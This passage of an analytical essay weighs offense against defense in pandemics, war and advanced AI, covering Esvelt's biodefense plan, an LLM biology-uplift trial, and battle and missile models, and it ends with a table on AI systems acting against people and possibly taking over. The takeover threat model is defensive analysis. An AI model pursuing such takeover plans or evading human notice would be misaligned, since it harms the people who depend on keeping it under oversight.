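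An attacker who wants to wreck ten bridges usually has to carry out ten attacks. A contagious disease copies itself in each person it infects, so the harm can grow enormously without further effort or spending by whoever started it. Human bodies are also alike enough that a new disease can spread almost anywhere, much as one flaw exposes every computer that runs the same program.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the laboratory skills to misuse a pandemic virus if they knew of a suitable one. Nobody had then credibly identified a virus that would cause a new pandemic, but some well-meaning research projects were trying to and planned to publish their findings. Esvelt warned that publishing the identity of such a virus would immediately inform everyone with the skills to misuse it.

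Few of them would want to use it. Esvelt argues that powerful states gain little from a weapon they can't aim, and that extremists who want to coerce others would rather make threats. The danger comes from "zealots", who want mass death and so resemble Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Esvelt thinks such a catastrophe isn't especially likely, but he considers even a tiny chance of one intolerable.

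Esvelt doubts that medicine could respond in time. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the US population and as much as half of Europe's within 100 days of scientists sequencing it in November 2021. Esvelt expects that a deliberate outbreak could spread considerably faster.

Even so, Esvelt believes that a civilization could make itself nearly immune to such attacks at a small fraction of what governments spend on their armed forces. The plan has three parts:

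- **Delay:** Countries would agree to ban experiments that identify pandemic viruses, and companies would screen all orders for synthetic DNA. Esvelt estimates that screening could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold.
- **Detect:** Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from major airports, which could reveal a spreading disease that nobody was looking for. This would cost at most a couple of billion dollars a year.
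- **Defend:** Essential workers would have excellent protective equipment, and buildings would have cleaner air.

If Esvelt is right, the attacker's advantage in biology depends partly on which protections societies have chosen to buy.

### An outbreak can end while people are still catching the disease

On the attack-surface argument, a defender who leaves one gap loses. In an epidemic, defenders can leave many gaps and still win.

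Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people that each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. If protective measures prevent a share c of these infections, each case leads to only R × (1 − c) others, and the outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1:

R × (1 − c) < 1, which means c > 1 − 1/R

When R is 3, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. The table starts with 1,000 cases and shows how many new ones there would be in the tenth round of infection.

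| Share of infections prevented | New infections per case | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59 million |
| 50% | 1.5 | 57,700 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 6,200 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 350 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 6 |

Preventing 70% of infections is enough to end the outbreak. No single measure has to prevent that many. Suppose that vaccination, better ventilation and staying home when sick each independently prevent 40% of infections. Together they leave 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of infections, so each case infects only 0.65 others.

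Garfinkel and Dafoe's fourth condition was that an attack achieves something if it succeeds at any one point. That holds for an attacker who only wants to make somebody sick, but one who wants a pandemic needs the disease to keep spreading from person to person, and defenders can prevent that without protecting everyone. Starting with ten times as many cases leads to about ten times as many infections, but it doesn't raise the share of people who must be protected to stop the spread.

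The threshold can still be hard to reach. It is 90% when R is 10. When R is 3, a vaccine that prevents 60% of infections can't end an outbreak by itself even if everybody takes it. People also don't mix evenly, so a disease can keep spreading in a community with little protection after it has died out elsewhere. And people still catch the disease after the threshold is crossed, while the outbreak is shrinking. If each case infects 0.9 others, 1,000 cases lead to about 9,000 more before the outbreak ends, compared with 1,500 if each infects 0.6 others.

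### Designed in a day, delivered in a year

The number of people an outbreak harms also depends on how soon protection arrives. According to Esvelt, scientists can now design an effective vaccine of the newest kind within 24 hours of sequencing a virus. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines within 12 months of the virus's discovery, a process that usually takes a decade or more (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026, *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*). The first person vaccinated outside a clinical trial received a dose on December 8, 2020. Testing, approval and manufacturing therefore took up nearly all of that first year.

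Delivery took longer still. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted 40% of people vaccinated by the end of 2021, and COVAX, a program for sharing vaccines among countries, had a target of 20%. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that vaccine shortages kept the world from meeting these targets.

Short delays in protection can lead to many more deaths. Officials in Rio de Janeiro had recorded 490,821 cases and 28,215 deaths by the time vaccination began there. The modeling study *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* estimates that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster would have prevented some 15,000 later deaths in Rio.

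Measures that are too weak to end an outbreak can buy time for a vaccine. Suppose that each case infects three others, and that this takes a week. After 14 weeks, or 98 days, a single case has grown to 4.8 million new cases a week:

3¹⁴ ≈ 4,800,000

If masks, ventilation and caution reduce the three to 1.2, the outbreak is still growing, but the figure after 14 weeks is only 13:

1.2¹⁴ ≈ 13

A vaccine that arrived after 100 days would come far too late in the first case and in plenty of time in the second.

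### The first real test of the 100-day goal

After COVID-19, governments and health organizations set a goal of making tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded in January that this was "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research and development had fallen again, several candidate drugs had dropped out, and many of the rest were stuck in early development.

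Less than four months later, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus. A licensed vaccine existed for a related virus, but not for this one. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases, funded several new candidates.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the declaration | What happened |
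|---|---|---|
| May 15 | 0 | The country declares the outbreak |
| August 25 | 102 | Two new vaccines are in early human trials, but regulators have approved none |
| September 13 | 121 | Over 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths |
| October 26 | 164 | A trial begins to test whether the vaccine for the related virus also works against this one |
| November 30 | 199 | The first volunteers in that trial receive a vaccine designed for this virus |

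The September figures come from CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), and the trial's start date comes from Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). By November 29 the DRC had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). These totals made the outbreak the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

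The response was nonetheless much faster than in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), written for CEPI, reports that researchers gave the first volunteers an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. That step took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic, even though scientists had already begun work on a vaccine. The manufacturer of one candidate vaccine needed only 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials.

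Much of the remaining delay had little to do with biology. Lurie and Kelland say that CEPI needed $128 million in emergency funding to avoid delays to the later trials, and that health workers couldn't find cases and trace contacts well enough to support an effective rollout. CEPI has an interest in arguing for more money, but the dates support its view that vaccine design was no longer the main obstacle. More money can't remove all of the delay, though, because researchers have to wait to see whether vaccinated people stay well.

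Contact tracing matters so much because the trial offers vaccines to the contacts of people with confirmed infections. If health workers can find them, a limited supply goes to the people most likely to catch the disease and pass it on. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the manufacturer has made about 620,000 doses. That is far too few for the whole country but could be plenty for the contacts.

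### Lives saved and dollars spent

Vaccines that arrive late can still prevent many deaths. Watson and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues estimate a much lower 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) from 2020 to 2024, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. HealthDay (2025) reports that the lower estimate amounts to one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, and that 82% of the deaths prevented were among people vaccinated before they were ever infected. Both estimates depend on models because researchers can't observe what would have happened without vaccines.

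*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that childhood vaccination against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, or about three million a year. About 94 million of those deaths would have been from measles.

These figures count against Persson and Savulescu's claim that technology has produced no instrument for good comparable to weapons of mass destruction, because vaccines have saved far more people than such weapons have killed. But saving 154 million lives took a great many people 50 years, and a large nuclear war could kill that many far more quickly. So the claim looks wrong about the good and harm that people have actually done, but it may still be right about how much good or harm a few people could do in a short time.

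Benjamin and colleagues estimate that developing and delivering the COVID-19 vaccines cost $79.4 billion through the first year of vaccination, with benefits of roughly $60 to $809 for every dollar spent. They rely on the model by Watson and colleagues, whose estimates of deaths prevented run as high as 20 million. If the true number was 2.5 million, the benefits might be only an eighth as large, but the low end of the range would still be about $7 for every dollar.

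Defense can be a good investment even when the balance favors offense. Suppose that a group could start a pandemic like COVID-19 for $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration. Vaccines alone would cost the defenders almost 8,000 times as much, and millions of people would die before the vaccines arrived. For an attacker with that ability, offense would dominate by a wide margin. As Tabarrok's argument predicts, the defenders would pay for the vaccines because the alternative is much worse, but paying would not narrow the gap between the two sides' costs.

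### Protection against diseases nobody has identified

Vaccines have to match a particular disease or family of diseases, but respirators, ventilation and germ-killing light don't, so people can buy and install them before an outbreak begins.

Esvelt suggests starting with the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and health care, because a society can survive a terrible epidemic if they are able to keep working. The equipment would be an improved version of existing respirators that blow filtered air into a mask. Esvelt estimates that a good one could reduce a very heavy exposure, 10,000 infectious units of virus, to between one and six. A stockpile would cost less than $300 per person for about a seventh of the population. For a country of 350 million people, that is

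50 million workers × $300 = $15 billion

As of 2022, nobody had developed equipment that was both this reliable and comfortable enough to wear all day. The figure of one to six units comes from a calculation rather than a trial.

Cleaner air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and Esvelt reports that passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 than people in other indoor spaces. Ventilating ordinary buildings that well would be expensive and often noisy.

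Esvelt is more hopeful about a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs but can't penetrate the outer layer of skin or eyes. A small dose eliminates about 90% of the infectious germs in air or on surfaces, and a second equal dose would eliminate 90% of the rest, for a total of 99%. However, Esvelt wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested how well the light prevents infections. It would probably not be enough against a disease as contagious as measles, because people talking face to face breathe each other's air before the light has time to kill the germs in it.

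The few existing safety studies had found no harm at doses much higher than current guidelines allow, but one of the international bodies that set exposure limits had declined to change its guidance without more studies. To measure the effect on infections, Esvelt proposed installing lamps at many sites owned by the same organization, switching them on at a random half, and testing the occupants for a year.

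General protection has an economic advantage over guarding a bridge, because it also prevents ordinary colds and flu. Esvelt cites an estimate that infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. In 2022, lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters. If ten people work in that much space, illness costs about $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of the illness to pay for themselves. Few employers would expect that much, since people also catch diseases at home. But if the price fell by 90%, preventing 5% to 10% of illness would be enough. Employers would then have a reason to buy the lamps even if they thought an attack would never happen.

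### Skilled attackers who failed

The cost of starting a pandemic is much less certain than the losses it would cause. The best-known attempt by a private group to develop biological weapons was made by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Seiichi Endo, a virologist with graduate training, started the cult's biological program in 1990 and worked on it until his arrest in 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), by Richard Danzig and co-authors, judged the biological program a failure.

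Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that such failures are common because the work depends on skills people learn through practice and can't easily pass on in writing. Bad management makes the problem worse, and even well-funded government programs have struggled with it. Slayton makes a similar point about industrial machinery, where attackers can't steal knowledge that engineers have never written down.

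Esvelt draws a different lesson from Aum Shinrikyo. Endo's case shows that some people have both scientific training and a willingness to commit mass murder, and Esvelt thinks that someone with the same background would find a biological attack much easier to carry out now. Scientists increasingly write instructions meant to make unwritten skill unnecessary. Esvelt cites an estimate that other laboratories can typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance after one year, undergraduates after five, and high school students after 12 or 13.

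Both views can be partly right, because the need for hands-on skill may still stop most people even as it stops fewer each year. Aum Shinrikyo is also only one case, and a group that failed without attacking anyone might have remained unknown.

### A trial with 153 novices

Watching beginners try is a more direct way to find out how much skill matters. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for work with viruses. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The companies had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

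The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

This doesn't show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Participants with AI did better on most of the tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

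The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one project. Most participants failed anyway, which supports Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. But they were beginners with eight weeks, so the trial is weak evidence about people with Endo's training.

The models have improved a great deal since the trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Anthropic, one of these companies, added protections in May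 2025 to Claude Opus 4, which was later available to participants in the trial, and described them as a precaution.

These decisions are compatible with the trial, because failing to rule out a danger doesn't show that it exists. They depend on how much risk a company will accept as well as how much help it expects a model to give.

### What fifty quiet years can tell us

Nobody is known to have deliberately started a pandemic. That is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of such an attack were 2% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would be

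0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

If the chance of an attack were 2% a year, the chance of fifty years without one would be about 36%. If it were 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 95%. Fifty years without an attack therefore favor the lower figure by a factor of only two to three. But if an attack would kill 20 million people, a 2% annual chance means an average of 400,000 deaths a year, and 0.1% means 20,000.

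Waiting for more data doesn't help much, because the technology changes in the meantime. Most of those 50 years passed before modern biotechnology was cheap, so they are even weaker evidence about the next ten. Researchers also can't calculate how often attempts fail, because they don't know how many people have tried.

Natural outbreaks happen often enough to show how quickly defenders can respond. In 2026 they took 199 days to begin testing a vaccine designed for the Bundibugyo virus on people at risk. But no one designs a natural outbreak to defeat the response, whereas Esvelt thinks capable attackers could choose or alter a disease so that known vaccines and drugs wouldn't work. That is why the plan relies on protective equipment and clean air. Similarly, in the earlier network experiments, targeted damage was far more destructive than random damage, so a defense that copes well with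 natural epidemics might do badly against a deliberate one.

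## Have weapons favored attackers in war?

Armies have attacked each other for thousands of years, so war offers much more evidence about deliberate attackers than biology does. People have also been trying to judge whether weapons favor attackers or defenders for longer in war than in any other field, and have made some of their most damaging mistakes there.

### Quick victories that never came

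By 1914 all the European great powers had adopted plans to attack, and their leaders generally expected a short war, but the war lasted more than four years. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre had argued for a larger standing army because a war would "already have been settled" by the time France mobilized its reservists, three or four weeks later.

Van Evera traces the defenders' advantage to four technologies. Fast-firing guns, barbed wire and trenches made it very hard for attackers to win at any point of attack, and railroads made it hard for them to exploit a success. Defenders could bring up fresh troops by train, but attackers couldn't use the same lines, because countries laid their tracks to different widths and retreating troops destroyed the lines behind them.

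The new guns made killing much easier, which helped defenders. Attackers had to leave cover and cross open ground, while defenders could fire from a trench. A weapon can therefore be extremely destructive and still make attacking harder.

Leaders had been overconfident before. In 1792, at the start of the wars with revolutionary France, a Prussian leader told officers that they wouldn't need many horses because the "comedy" would soon be over. The wars continued, with interruptions, until 1815. Van Evera argues that Soviet, British and French leaders made the opposite mistake in the late 1930s by underestimating how effectively tanks could attack, which made them less worried about German expansion and less willing to unite against it.

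### Three attackers for every defender

According to an old military rule of thumb, attackers need three times as many troops as defenders to break through. The reasoning is that attackers expose themselves as they advance, while defenders can stay behind cover. In 1989 the political scientist John Mearsheimer defended the rule in the journal *International Security*, and Joshua Epstein argued in the same issue that it didn't fit the history of battles.

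Part of the difficulty is that the rule applies to the point of attack, not to the two armies as a whole, as Garfinkel and Dafoe explain. Suppose each side has 100,000 soldiers on a front with ten sectors, and the defender puts 10,000 in each. The attacker can send 30,000 into one sector and still have 70,000 to hold the other nine. It then outnumbers the defender by 3 to 1 in that sector, at least until reinforcements arrive. Germany conquered France in 1940, although by Van Evera's figures its advantage in deployed divisions in 1939 was only about 1.2 to 1 (103 to 84).

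Analysts also disagree about whether to count soldiers or adjust for the quality of each side's equipment. Adjusting can substantially change a 3-to-1 ratio.

Records of past battles can't easily settle the question either, because commanders choose when to attack. If they attack at 1.5 to 1 only when the enemy is badly trained or unprepared, the records will show many victories at that ratio, even if typical defenders could have held out against such an attack.

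### Did wars come when conquest was easy?

Van Evera tested whether war is more common when conquest is easier. He rated the balance between offense and defense in Europe in eight periods by asking whether weapons and doctrine favored attackers, whether geography and social order did, and whether other countries were likely to help the victim. He describes the ratings as his own estimates and says he weighted each factor roughly as historians usually do.

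| Period | Military factors favored | All factors together favored | Leaders believed they favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
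| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war correlated loosely with the real balance between offense and defense, and very closely with what leaders believed about it. The difference comes mostly from 1890–1918, when leaders wrongly thought attackers had the advantage.

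Van Evera judges that military factors favored attackers in only two of the table's eight periods, or about 50 of the 200 years after 1792. Even then, he writes, conquest was never easy in an absolute sense.

Conquest seems to have become easy in ancient China. Van Evera notes that China had two hundred independent states in the 700s BCE, but only seven by the late 400s and one by the late 200s. He attributes this to huge infantry armies, which could march past border forts, and to better siege engines.

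One weakness of the European test is that Van Evera rated the balance already knowing when the wars had happened. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objects more specifically that Van Evera counts diplomacy as part of the balance. If Britain's willingness to resist aggressors counts as a defensive advantage, then the claim that defensive advantages bring peace comes close to saying that there is less war when countries act to prevent it.

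Fearon prefers to judge the offense-defense balance by how wars are fought. Defense dominates if wars between roughly equal opponents last for years with few decisive battles, and offense dominates if they are short and decisive. By this standard, defenders had the advantage from 1648 to 1789, when wars typically lasted for years, and attackers had it from 1815 to 1914. The second period was much more peaceful, so Fearon finds that war was less common when offense was stronger.

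His explanation is that a strong offense makes war riskier. When defense dominates, a king can fight over a border province without much risk of losing the throne, but when offense dominates, the enemy may march into the capital. Van Evera thinks the logic is sound but has found very few policymakers who reasoned this way.

In *Offense-Defense Theory*, Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) tested statistically whether shifts in the offense-defense balance helped explain how many wars and lesser military disputes occurred over time across the international system. Their results cast doubt on the theory and suggested that other theories of international relations are important for explaining these conflicts.

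That could mean that the balance has little effect on war, or that a single worldwide figure measures the balance badly, which is much the same problem O'Keefe found with Tabarrok's data on war deaths. Either way, we can't learn which side the balance favors from a test of whether it causes wars.

### Why the ratings disagree

Van Evera and Fearon give opposite ratings to most of the 19th century because they interpret the same wars differently. Fearon counts short, decisive wars, such as Prussia's victories over Austria and France, as evidence that attackers had the advantage. Van Evera attributes the attackers' opportunity at that time mainly to diplomacy, because Britain and Russia stood aside, and thinks that some military factors favored attackers while others favored defenders.

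Scholars also disagree about whether to assume that armies use their weapons well. Fearon points out that tanks supposedly favored attackers in the 1930s, yet analysts of the Cold War generally thought that defenders had the advantage in central Europe, where both sides had many tanks. If France and Britain had used tanks as skillfully as Germany did, defenders might have had the advantage in the 1930s too. In that case, German methods changed the balance of power between countries, not the balance between attack and defense.

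Critics have called the offense-defense balance a "gross megavariable" because it combines so many factors, according to a book review from Air University Press. They also complain that the theory relies too heavily on the First World War. Fearon had similarly argued that the war was both the main source of ideas about the balance and the main test of them.

In *Military Power*, Biddle studied individual battles rather than rating whole periods, to test his theory that force employment matters more than weapons or numbers alone. He rated how well each army used the modern system and compared that with the ground it gained and the losses it suffered. Two of the battles turned out differently than one would expect from the weapons of the time. In March 1918, in a war famous for stalemate, German troops with hardly any tanks broke through the British trenches. In July 1944, three British armored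 divisions with massive air support failed to break through deep German defenses near Caen.

Biddle also used a computer simulation of a one-sided tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War. When the simulated Iraqi troops stopped making certain mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, American losses rose sharply, even though both sides' weapons stayed the same. These tests are good evidence that the same weapons can produce very different results, but weaker evidence about what weapons do to typical armies, since a few well-chosen battles can't show how often skill outweighs technology.

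### When both armies grow

The size of the armies matters too. Garfinkel and Dafoe model an attacker who tries to break through a front that has N points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its D soldiers evenly. The attacker concentrates, but can't usefully put more than M soldiers at one point, because they would get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. To break through, the attackers at a point must outnumber the defenders there by a factor of B. The number who get through a point with M attackers is

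M − B × D/N

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose the front has ten points, at most 10,000 attackers fit at each, and the 3-to-1 rule holds, so B is 3. The table shows what happens if the two armies are always equal in size.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 7,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 8,000 |
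| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 0 |

At first, larger armies let slightly more attackers through. But once the defender has a third of M at every point, the attacker can't achieve a 3-to-1 advantage anywhere. This happens when

D = N × M/B = 10 × 10,000/3 ≈ 33,000 soldiers

Beyond that, the defender has saturated the front, and adding equal numbers to both armies doesn't help the attacker.

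The model leaves out reinforcements and differences in terrain, but it fits some of the history. Van Evera says that the mass armies of revolutionary France helped attackers because these armies could bypass border forts. By the First World War, armies were large enough to cover the whole western front. Attackers could no longer go around the defenders, so further growth in army size helped the defense.

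Garfinkel and Dafoe also apply the model to the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. A long deception campaign forced German commanders to spread their troops among many possible landing sites. The Allies still struggled, suffering several times as many casualties as the defenders. They were also running out of room to concentrate their troops, and one of the five beaches was congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that Germany could have defended every plausible site more comfortably if both sides had had far more troops.

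### When both sides fire more missiles

Missile defense works differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a textbook model in which an attacker fires A missiles at a warship, and the defender divides D interceptors equally among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each missile that gets past has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

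Suppose P is 80%, Q is 90%, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. The chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so each missile has a 3.6% chance of hitting. The last column shows how many interceptors the defender would need to keep the expected hits at 3.6 as the attack grows.

| Missiles | Interceptors at two per missile | Expected hits | Interceptors needed for only 3.6 hits |
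|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 3.6 | 200 (two each) |
| 500 | 1,000 | 18 | 1,500 (three each) |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 90 | 10,000 (four each) |

At a fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles, hits grow in proportion to the attack. To keep hits constant as the attack grows, the defender has to fire more interceptors at each missile. If missiles and interceptors cost the same, the defender has to spend twice as much as the attacker to limit the damage to 3.6 hits in the first row, and four times as much in the last. The ratio-for-success therefore rises slowly with the size of the exchange.

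A defender with enough time can save interceptors by firing one and sending a second only if the first misses. Each missile still has a 4% chance of getting past, but the defender uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per missile instead of two. The formula assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fools one may also fool the next.

Interceptors probably can't saturate the sky the way soldiers can saturate a front, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might come closer to doing so. Drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn, so very large swarms could plausibly favor defenders eventually, though this is far from certain.

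### What interception costs

Recent wars have tested missile defenses on a large scale. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel's military said that it and its allies intercepted 99% of them. A widely reported Israeli estimate put the cost of that night's defense at a little over $1 billion. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in 12 days, and Israel's defense ministry reported a success rate of about 86%.

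Both rates come from the defender, and the first includes slow drones, which are much easier to hit than ballistic missiles. If 500 missiles are heading for targets, 5 get through at a 99% interception rate and 70 get through at 86%.

The cost of an interception varies widely. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while estimates for an Iranian-designed attack drone are often in the tens of thousands of dollars. If each drone costs $40,000, a defender who uses one Patriot per drone spends 100 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has therefore turned to small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If each interceptor costs $4,000 and the defender uses one per attacking drone, the defender spends a tenth as much as the attacker, so the ease of destroying things helps the defender.

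There is no such cheap substitute for the interceptors used against ballistic missiles, and factories can make only so many of them, so the shortage that OSW warned of in Ukraine would be hard to fix quickly, even with more money.

### Drones and the front in Ukraine

Before the war in Ukraine showed what small drones could do, many commentators expected larger ones to favor attackers because air defenses would struggle to detect them. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They extended Biddle's theory to the air, where each side tries to find the other while staying hidden. Aircraft have to avoid radar, but a radar gives away its position when it searches, so both attackers and defenders need great skill and advanced equipment.

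Calcara and colleagues examined the campaign in western Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. The armies' air defenses, jamming equipment, and training varied across these conflicts. They concluded that drones were unlikely to shift the balance toward offense, because air defenses and jamming could defeat them. Drones also depended on skilled staff and expensive supporting equipment, so they were unlikely to make weak armies equal to strong ones.

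Their study covered drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, which fly at medium altitude for many hours, so it provides little evidence about the small, cheap attack drones that both armies now use in enormous numbers in Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Seven Days Inside the Killzone* describes part of the front in the Donetsk region as a "kill zone" dominated by these drones, glide bombs and ground robots.

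Attackers have adapted by moving in tiny groups. A Ukrainian brigade near the town of Lyman says Russian soldiers try to slip through in groups of two to four (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*). This resembles the dispersion in Biddle's modern system, but groups that small can't easily seize much ground.

In the invasion model, drones could help defenders by making it too dangerous to gather troops, which would reduce M, the number of attackers who can usefully concentrate at one point. In the earlier example, cutting M from 10,000 to 5,000 would cut the force needed to saturate the front from about 33,000 soldiers to about 17,000. But drones also kill defenders in their trenches. If that lowered B from 3 to 1.5, the defender would need about 33,000 again. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

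The front has moved very little so far. According to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), in the last week of November 2026 Russia had a net loss of territory for the sixth reporting period in a row, while Ukraine made no gains. The newsletter judged that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas was very likely over.

The front still moves a little. UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground* reports President Zelenskyy's claim that Ukraine's offensives in 2026 retook more than 800 square kilometers, a little over 0.1% of the country. This slow movement is consistent with drones favoring defenders, but minefields, fortifications and troop shortages also slow attackers, so the pace alone doesn't show how much drones contribute.

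### Holding ground and protecting cities

Neither army could advance far, but both could still destroy things well behind the front. Ukraine brought down a span of the road bridge to Russian-occupied Crimea in November 2026. Three earlier attacks had done only temporary damage, according to Hill (2026) in *Ukraine Update*. This time Ukraine planned for months, spent weeks destroying nearby radars and air defenses, and then sent waves of drones and missiles until the span fell on the second night.

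Russia had similar trouble defending its oil refineries. Hill reports that when Ukraine paused its attacks on them for about two weeks in October, repairs increased fuel production. Once the attacks resumed, production fell at its fastest rate of the year.

An army trying to take territory has to get its soldiers across the ground alive, keep them supplied and resist counterattacks, while a missile only has to reach its target once. The defender of a front can also retreat a few kilometers and keep fighting, but a city, a bridge or a refinery can't move. The same war can therefore favor both defenders of territory and attackers of fixed targets.

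Even so, not every fixed target is easy to destroy. The bridge survived three attacks, and the fourth required a long campaign against its defenses. A city is harder to protect than a bridge because it has far more places to hit, and an attacker who wants to cause terror can choose any of them.

### Nuclear weapons

Even an excellent missile defense would be inadequate against a large nuclear attack. If it stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads, ten would still get through, and each could devastate a city. The nuclear powers have therefore relied mainly on deterrence, the threat of retaliation so terrible that nobody dares to attack. Van Evera explains that deterrence requires only that enough weapons survive a first strike, and that such a force is fairly cheap to maintain because nuclear weapons are small and immensely powerful. To attack safely, a state would have to destroy nearly all of them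 at once, which is extremely hard. Fearon adds that the advantage depends on how states deploy their weapons. Bombers crowded onto exposed airfields, for example, would make it tempting to strike first. Deterrence also doesn't make cities any harder to destroy, so it offers no protection against a leader who launches by mistake when a warning system fails, or against someone who doesn't fear retaliation.

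## Which asymmetries apply to advanced AI?

Retaliation deters governments because they have cities to lose. It is much less likely to deter an anonymous person who misuses AI, and nobody knows whether it would deter an AI system. The danger therefore depends on whether the attacker is one of many people misusing AI, a state using it against a rival, or an AI system acting against people. The table applies the entropy, fragility and attack-surface arguments to each threat.

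| Threat | Entropy argument | Fragility argument | Attack-surface argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people misusing AI | Holds for accidents but not for attacks, because attackers choose what to break | Holds in part, because AI can help people find critical parts but not always reach them | Holds for software that nobody patches, but not for epidemics, which defenders can stop without protecting everyone |
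| States using AI against each other | Fails for conquest, because a conqueror wants the territory in working order | Holds for power grids and other fixed targets that a state can hit again before crews repair them | Holds for spying, which may need only one way in, but not for a front that defenders have saturated |
| AI systems acting against people | Fails while AI systems need working power plants and chip factories, because most disorder would harm them too | Holds for human bodies, because nobody can reverse a death, but also for the machines that AI runs on | Holds if success in one field is enough to take over, but a plan with many steps gives people many chances to notice it |

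These answers leave out how good each side's AI is. Defenders may have much better models than most people who would misuse AI.

### The leader's head start

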